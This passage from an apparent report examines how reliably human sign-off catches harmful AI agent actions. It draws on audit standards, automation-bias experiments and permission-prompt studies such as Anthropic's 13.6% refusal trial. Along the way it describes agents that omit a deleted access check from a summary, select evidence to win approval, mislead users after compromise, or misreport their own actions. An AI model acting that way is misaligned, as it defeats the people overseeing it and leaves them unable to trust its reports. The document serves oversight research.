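This makes *a* a floor that skill cannot get below. At high dependence, a reviewer who cuts her error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only reduces the rate of harmful approvals from 1 in 180 to 1 in 200. If she keeps the 1 per cent error rate and the firm reduces the dependence from high to low, harmful approvals fall by a factor of more than eight. On these formulas, a firm whose reviewers rely heavily on the agent's account should give them independent evidence before paying to train them.

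Choosing which row of the table applies is harder. Analysts judge how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Those criteria suit a control room, but they don't directly cover a reviewer who reads evidence written by the party under review. The engineer who sees only a summary that omits the deleted check is in the bottom row, because nothing on her screen could lead her to refuse. If she also reads the code, the dependence is lower, though an assessor would have to guess by how much.

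According to Yang and Park, the handbook gives no documented basis for the weights and recommends revising them when data become available. But analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park began the revision with students who operated a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated values of *a* between 20 and 100 per cent, all above THERP's figure for moderate dependence. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Every published pair had at least one double failure, so pairs with little dependence may be missing. The same student also performed both actions, so the experiment did not test one party checking another. The data are too limited to replace the old weights, but they do not support choosing "low" dependence as the safe default.

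Yang and Park estimated dependence to be about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the simulator's display. They suggest that sharing an interface may itself link the failures, which is relevant to the design of approval screens. Their analysis is preliminary, and the model explained only about a third of the variation.

### Financial audit and the manager's review

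In auditing, the closest parallel to a human signing off on an AI agent's work is the *management review control*. A manager reads a monthly report, such as a list of unpaid invoices, and looks for anything that seems wrong. The company counts this review as protection against errors in its accounts, and the auditor has to decide whether to credit it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American public companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, the auditor tests whether a control, such as a manager's review, would work if people performed it as intended, and whether they do perform it that way. Asking the manager about the review gives the weakest evidence and is never enough by itself to show that the control works. Watching the manager do the review is better, inspecting the paperwork is better still, and repeating the review usually gives the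 strongest evidence.

Even a perfect review would miss errors if the report under review was wrong, so the auditor has to examine the report too. The PCAOB's Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 (2013) addresses this and, as the Journal of Accountancy reported, also discusses how to test management review controls. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) restates that if a control uses a system-generated report, the auditor should test both the control and the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness.

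The alert is staff guidance, but PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a binding standard, applies the same idea to the auditor's own evidence. An auditor who uses information from the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and consider whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. The statement "All 212 tests pass" would pass a check for accuracy but not one for relevance.

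Completeness also matters for spot checks. The PCAOB's staff give the example of an auditor who samples a company's newly bought assets. If the company's list of those assets is incomplete, the auditor may miss errors or fraud because the omitted items could not be sampled. A firm that samples an agent's actions from a list the agent compiled has the same problem.

Three other audit rules fit agent-made evidence surprisingly well:

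- **More of the same doesn't help.** Under AS 1105, extra evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. A reviewer who doubts the agent's summary gains little by asking for a longer one.
- **Outside records can change on the way.** If a company passes on an electronic record from its bank, the auditor should find out whether the company has modified it, or test the controls that would prevent this. Results from a test server need the same treatment if they reach the reviewer through the agent.
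- **Competence cannot replace objectivity.** Under AS 2201, auditors should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. By that standard, an agent's tests of its own code would not count towards a safety conclusion, even if the agent is an excellent programmer.

The PCAOB has since softened the rule on outside records. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the board said it would not fault auditors for skipping the separate test if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that makes the record unreliable. A firm could plausibly reach that conclusion about a log that the agent has no permission to edit, but would struggle to justify it for a results file in the agent's working folder.

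Auditors often fail to follow these rules. When PCAOB inspectors find possible deficiencies in an audit, they send the audit firm a comment form. In both the 2021 and 2022 inspections, about 17 per cent of these forms described inadequate testing of the accuracy and completeness of data and reports. That is a share of comment forms, not of all audits. Still, the auditors involved were trained professionals who knew an inspector might check their work, and few users who approve an agent's commands are in that position.

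### How far the rules carry over

The process safety and nuclear figures describe safeguards against accidents and honest errors. They probably give too much credit to human review of an agent whose training has rewarded approval, because such an agent may select evidence that will satisfy the reviewer, which a stuck gauge does not do.

Audit rules account for deliberate deception. AS 2201 says that a company's controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error. It tells auditors to consider whether managers could override the controls, and to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. But auditors are not expected to be experts in detecting forged documents, and they look for more evidence when something suggests that a document may not be authentic. A reviewer may see no such sign in false test results that are fluent and internally consistent.

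The numbers used in other safety fields transfer least well to human approval of AI agents' work. Many of them are expert judgements, and experts disagree. INERIS describes a 1985 exercise in which fifteen teams from eleven countries estimated the probability of human failure in the same nuclear incident. The exercise showed that the method was hard to apply and that the results were sensitive to users' judgement.

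The formulas of Bridges and colleagues show how far off such numbers can be for approvals. They start with a baseline error rate of 0.08 per cent and adjust it for practice and working conditions. The predicted rate is lowest at about 650 responses a year and about 14 times as high at 5,000, or twenty every working day. A dull task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies the rate by another five. Even then the predicted rate is only about 4 per cent, whereas human review missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. The consultants designed their method for alarms, which alert the operator to a problem, but an approval request usually looks like the harmless ones before it.

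Some differences favour the reviewer of an AI agent. A plant operator may have ten minutes before a tank overflows, but an engineer reviewing an agent's request can usually leave it pending until the next day. She can also demand more evidence or have a colleague run a new test. These advantages help only if her employer gives her the time and doesn't treat a delayed approval as a failure.

The rule on independence carries over much better than the figures, because it doesn't depend on how often people make mistakes. If the agent controls everything the reviewer sees, she cannot notice what it leaves out, however careful she is. The fields differ on what to do when she has some independent evidence. THERP would give her partial credit. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also permits a safeguard that shares some components with the failed system, but limits its credit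 to a factor of ten and requires companies to show in detail that the two are independent enough. Some companies find this so difficult that they claim no credit for any safeguard that works through the failed control system. A firm cannot show this independence if it doesn't know which parts of the approval screen its agent could have altered.

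## Experiments on automation bias, warning fatigue and social engineering

A reviewer with independent evidence can notice what an agent leaves out, but only if she looks at that evidence and believes it. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring of aircraft, psychologists studied whether people do this. They found that people often follow a machine even when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicts it.

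### Following the machine when the gauges disagree

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified aircraft simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

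The aid gave no alert for six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Automation bias could therefore lead users to miss an unannounced event (an *omission error*) or follow a wrong instruction (a *commission error*).

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. If each wrong instruction had been a harmful request, they would have caught about 35 per cent, even though the correct information was displayed.

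The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94 per cent. A reviewer may likewise know that her agent makes mistakes and still approve them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But on the twelve events where the aid failed, they got fewer than six right, while the unaided students got almost twelve. The aid therefore reduced the total harm from mistakes only if a mistake on one of those twelve events did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one. A leak of customers' invoices does far more harm than an ordinary coding error, so an agent's summary could make the engineer's reviews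 more accurate on average and still leave the firm less safe.

### Instructions, partners and accountability

Skitka's second experiment tested four remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some heard in training that they must verify every instruction, some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Only the training about errors had a significant effect, and only on commission errors. Students who received it followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 per cent after ordinary training.

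Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, which matters for firms that require two signatures. Across the whole experiment, crews followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If two people each did that independently, and either could stop the other, a pair would follow only about 29 per cent. The second student also had multiplication problems to work through, which may be one reason pairs showed no clear advantage. A second reviewer with a full day's work of her own is in a similar position.

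Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions does not reliably make them check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits that they would be held accountable, and this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. A firm can't make an engineer feel accountable just by putting their name on the approval record.

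The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any investigation that relies on a reviewer's account of what she checked, because she may sincerely recall a passing security test that the agent never ran.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental literature and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Skitka's result suggests that training did reduce commission errors, without preventing them. The review explains both effects mainly through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task, so expertise doesn't help if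 they are looking at something else. An engineer who approves requests between her own tasks has the same problem.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In medicine, experience gives only a little protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

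| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups perform almost identically when the AI's suggestions are right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on those images would see no benefit from experience and no danger from the AI. Part of the gap between the columns could come from differences between the images, because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not aided and unaided readings.

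A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared aided and unaided readings of mammograms in a pilot study published in July 2026, which AuntMinnie described in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers alone but only 39 per cent with the tool. Missing a cancer that the tool did not mark is an omission error, like missing the deleted access check when the agent's summary does not mention it.

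The readers did better on 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them with the tool and 21 per cent without it. Simply following the tool would probably have led them to clear fewer. This result and the earlier one both point towards clearing more patients, so the tool may have made the readers less suspicious in general. In one healthy case, the tool's marks carried suspicion scores of only 35 and 10 per cent, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

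Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers instead of 0.47, a small drop compared with the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers apparently kept looking at the images but found less in them. If the same is true of approvals, the time a reviewer spends on a request is weak evidence that she checked it, and firms should be careful about judging reviewers by it.

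Radiologists were more accurate overall with AI support in an eye-tracking study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and there was no evidence that AI support changed their reading time. But overall accuracy does not show how the radiologists performed when the AI was wrong, which is the information needed for a safety assessment.

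### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

Automation bias leads reviewers to defer too readily to an AI, but reviewers who often overrule it can also be a weak safeguard, as an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany between June and August 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

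The researchers randomly varied the help the professionals received. Some had none, some saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had counted.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and on average they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation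 bias.

The discriminatory AI still changed the professionals' decisions. Those who worked alone somewhat favoured women, but those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap, but not the preference by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

A high refusal rate does not prove careful review, because a reviewer may refuse harmless requests as often as harmful ones. The difference between those two rates shows the reviewer's judgement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the corresponding difference between the discriminatory AI and the fair one was roughly zero.

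The 13 professionals who were interviewed said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The engineer with the invoice page might want both too.

### When a person improves on the AI

The largest collection of evidence on people working with AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as in a sign-off.

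On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines very different results for two types of task. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions with a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing, but gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text. The gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was.

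It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
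| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a reviewer adds most when she knows something relevant that the agent does not, such as which customers may share an account, and least when she has to judge whether code is correct and the agent is the better programmer.

A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth keeping. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. With no review, the agent carries out all 1,000, and 97 per cent of those decisions are correct. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful requests but also refuses 50 harmless ones is right only 93.5 per cent of the time. Yet she halves the number of harmful actions, and most of her mistakes cause only some delay. Many experiments in the meta-analysis measured accuracy, which counts approving a harmful request and refusing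 a harmless one as equal errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence, which is more worrying for approvals. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because people rarely had a chance to learn. Reviewing the same 74 papers, they found only ten that included conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

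When people saw explanations but never learned the outcome, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by an estimated 0.3, though the true difference could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that provided it may explain the difference. Still, the pattern matches the disclosure game, in which players also needed feedback to improve. An engineer who reads an agent's explanations but rarely learns which approvals caused problems is in the condition that had the worst results.

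### Warnings that people stop seeing

Software developers had a similar problem with security warnings well before they had AI agents. Warnings interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and most people have dismissed many of them without harm. The decline in response to something repeated is called *habituation*, and part of it happens before people consciously decide anything. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they viewed repeated warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

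*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) followed people through a five-day working week and found that habituation persisted despite a night's rest between days. In a later three-week field experiment, reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), users' compliance with warnings about app permissions fell substantially.

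All three studies also tested *polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next. People habituated to these more slowly, and in the field experiment compliance was still high after three weeks. The BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 per cent improvement from slight changes in appearance. Designers of approval screens could use the technique to help people notice a request, but it doesn't help them judge whether the code is safe.

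People can heed a warning without understanding it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned the warning that Google's Chrome browser displays when a connection may not be private. Nearly 30 per cent more users chose the safe option, but the researchers write that they failed to make a warning people understand. The new design could steer confused users because the browser's makers knew which choice was safer. The designer of an approval screen usually can't do this, because they don't know whether a particular request is harmful.

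### Phishing and the browser's warning

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful. Its most familiar form is *phishing*, in which a message or website imitates one the victim trusts. Phishing messages typically use a familiar name or an official tone and press for a quick response. An agent's request can have some of the same features without any intent to deceive. It comes from a tool the engineer uses every day, it is written confidently, and her work often stops until she answers.

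Warnings can still stop people who are already on their way to a phishing site. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about phishing and malicious software, and about a quarter of Chrome's. If every warning had been correct, the catch rates would be about 90 per cent for Firefox users and 75 per cent for Chrome users, far above the 35 per cent in Skitka's first experiment.

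The results were worse for warnings about insecure connections, which users ignored a third of the time in Firefox and 70 per cent of the time in Chrome. These warnings often appear on harmless sites whose owners have made a technical mistake, so users may have learned to disregard them. This would fit the idea that people take alarms more seriously when false ones are rare. But Akhawe and Felt observed real users without assigning them to different alarm rates, and the warnings also differed in wording and design.

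The phishing warnings had a big advantage over the gauges in the flight simulator because they stopped users and stated the danger, while the gauges helped only people who looked at them. The browser also takes its information from somewhere other than the suspicious site. A separate alarm for deleted access checks would have both advantages, while an optional log would have only the independent source. But an alarm won't sound for a danger its software isn't set up to detect, just as a browser gives no warning about a new phishing site it doesn't recognise.

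### Unused and missing evidence

These studies support different conclusions depending on whether people could have found the truth.

| Study | Truthful evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | Accurate gauges and map on the same screen | Students followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The mammogram | Even very experienced radiologists graded only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
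| AuntMinnie, on the Nottingham study | The mammogram | Readers found 39% of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 71% alone |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | A statement that the AI took account of gender and nationality, but not the applicants' results | Professionals followed it as readily as the fair AI |
| Akhawe and Felt | A warning from the browser | Users turned back from 75 to 90% of phishing and malware warnings |

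Missing information cannot explain the failures in the first three rows. An independent log on the engineer's screen would remove one obstacle, but this evidence suggests she may well follow the agent's account anyway.

In other experiments, participants did not get the information they needed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see that the AI was biased, but they never saw how well an applicant had actually done. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman and others that some experiments on AI advice gave participants no way to identify the right answer, so even an ideal decision-maker would have failed. Such results are weak evidence about human carelessness, but the experiments are a fair model of an approval screen that contains only the agent's summary.

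These percentages should not go into a risk assessment for an agent. In the flight simulator, checking took only a glance at a gauge, while the engineer has to read code and work out what it does, so her catch rate could be lower. But she can also wait and run new tests, which could make it higher. The machine errors were also far more common than harmful requests are likely to be, at 12 in 100 events for the students and 12 in 50 images for Dratsch's radiologists. People who see errors that often have more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one harmful request a month.

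In the flight simulator and in Dratsch's experiment, the researchers also decided in advance when the machine would fail, and the machine did not defend its mistakes. Skitka's aid displayed a short instruction, but a coding agent can write several plausible paragraphs on why the check was redundant, and more if the engineer objects.

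## Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closer to the engineer's work, where harmful requests are rare.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a study. They worked with a coding agent in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

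The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the checker alone stopped 800 commands and the tester alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped roughly 110.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
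| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The prompt showed the command accurately, with no misleading summary, so independent evidence would have given the testers no new information about what they were approving. Most professional testers should have understood a plainly dangerous command, so they most likely did not really read it.

The results over time fit this. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after seeing 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may have a different cause, since people who click through prompts quickly would be more likely to reach a fiftieth one.

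### The reduction in risk

If every refusal stops the action, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent reduces the expected loss by 13.6 per cent. If an agent makes 100 harmful requests a year and each would cost the firm £1,000, the sign-off lowers the expected loss from £100,000 to £86,400. The expected loss would be £95,000 at the catch rate for long sessions, and about £11,000 with the checker alone.

The testers therefore reduced the risk by a factor of 1.16. A plant operator's response to an alarm is usually credited with a factor of ten. If the agent made 16 per cent more harmful requests, the risk would be as high as it was without the testers.

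The testers also caught few of the commands that the checker missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have missed 110. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected total would have been about 100. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the checker blocked but 5 per cent of those it allowed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

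### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic had spent months improving the checker and was justifying its decision to make it the default. That is a reason for caution about the 89 per cent, because a checker's score depends heavily on which commands the experimenters choose. Choosing plainly dangerous commands should have helped the testers too, so it doesn't explain why they did so badly. Subtler commands would probably have got past even more testers.

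The stronger objection is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who approves the deletion of a practice project may be careless, or may not mind losing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that oversight varied with the task's risk and complexity, trust in the agent and time pressure. The testers might have been more careful with their employer's live database. However, they knew they were being watched, which tends to make people more careful.

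Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. These users had something at stake, but they chose their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

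The published results also leave out how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones after 50 prompts.

In a blog post the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He was less satisfied with the alternative, because the checker still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to attacks. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, had already found that the checker missed considerably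 more than Anthropic reported when it was unclear how far the user's permission extended. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Reviewers who expect trouble

People do much better when they know that some of the requests are dangerous. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands.

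If Anthropic's testers could recognise a dangerous command as well as these players, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would mean that only about 15 per cent of them really looked. The estimate is rough because the commands and the people were different. Wauters also notes that players knew it was a test and that about 34 per cent of the commands were threats, far more than in everyday work. Some players did well by refusing almost everything. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

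People without a software background can also make useful decisions if the prompts are clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

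The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and approved 94 per cent of the necessary ones. Many of their apparent mistakes involved one unrequested action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 allowed it, and they may have been happy for the assistant to make the call. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68 per cent of the unrequested actions.

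Showing people fewer prompts did not help. For a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants, who blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions. But the session took only about 11 minutes, so approval fatigue had little time to build up in either group.

A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Yan compared the designs as a whole and did not isolate why people approved so many. Perhaps people felt that the rules they had written were already protecting them, much as some of Skitka's students felt that the computer aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

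Supervision also looked useful in a study of manipulative web pages, which use tricks such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to do half of 16 web tasks themselves and to watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser, doing the rest. People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when doing the task themselves for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. With pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, 33 per cent avoided it when doing the task themselves and 80 per cent when supervising.

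Part of this success may be due to Operator, which the researchers had chosen as the most cautious of six agents. The participants also often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without recognising the manipulation. Stopping did them no harm in an experiment, but at work it would mean many abandoned tasks. They noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected.

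### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation very similar to the engineer's request, which comes with 212 passing tests. It asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

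They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An engineer's stated confidence in a change is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so a firm can't conclude that making reviewers wait longer would double their catch rate.

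Feedback may have helped a great deal. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The result is still consistent with the findings from the disclosure game and the studies of AI advice.

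A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a firm that plants known errors to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

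### Agents that work against their users

The studies so far gave people accurate prompts or the real code. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker has compromised the agent and its output misleads the user. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and booking travel. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security.

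Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent answered "yes" or "unsure", and only 2.7 per cent correctly described what was wrong. Noticing something odd is easier than refusing to go on, so these figures are not catch rates. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, but noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks in it.

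The figure rose to 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious. The paper gives two sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the figure from about 10 to 50 per cent for a web search, but only from 8 to 15 per cent for a travel booking. Among people who still noticed nothing, the stronger warnings often increased trust in the system. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

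Li and colleagues describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other users. With the general disclaimer, 6.8 per cent of the professionals and 9.6 per cent of the others noticed, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of 69 and 114 people. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection. Skill did matter in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent. Finding those defects was a programming problem, while Li and colleagues' participants first had to suspect the agent.

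Li and colleagues also propose training people with simulated attacks. Over 90 per cent of the participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. But the researchers did not test them again, and people who have just caught an attack need the training least. The programming study provides better evidence for this kind of training, because participants' actual behaviour improved after feedback.

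An agent can also mislead its supervisor when no attacker is involved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm supervise an agent that operates a web browser. During one participant's order of a pizza and side dishes, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two. In another task, participants had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

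### Warnings, stakes and evidence compared

| Study | Were reviewers warned? | What they had at stake | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but they knew they were being evaluated | Nothing of their own | True command | Refused 13.6% |
| Wauters | Yes | A game score | True command | Caught about 66%, or 88% of obviously destructive commands |
| Yan, approval of every action | No, but they first answered questions about similar actions | Nothing of their own | True description | Blocked 59.6% |
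| Dissanayake and colleagues | Told that the checks were incomplete | Nothing of their own | Real code, incomplete checks | Fixed 28% of hidden defects, then 51% after feedback |
| Li and colleagues | General disclaimer only | Nothing of their own | Misleading output | Noticed 8.6% |

None of these experiments put the participants' own money, data or work at risk, so the objection to Anthropic's study applies to the others too. But Wauters's players and Yan's participants caught most of the harmful requests even though they had nothing serious to lose. The lack of a stake therefore can't fully explain the 13.6 per cent.

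Expecting trouble is a more plausible explanation, but the experiments do not separate its effect from the effect of how often trouble occurred. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, 7 of Yan's 18 actions went beyond the task, and a third of the programming tasks had a hidden defect. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. An employer can easily warn the engineer that her agent may make dangerous requests, but the warning may not have much effect after a month of harmless ones.

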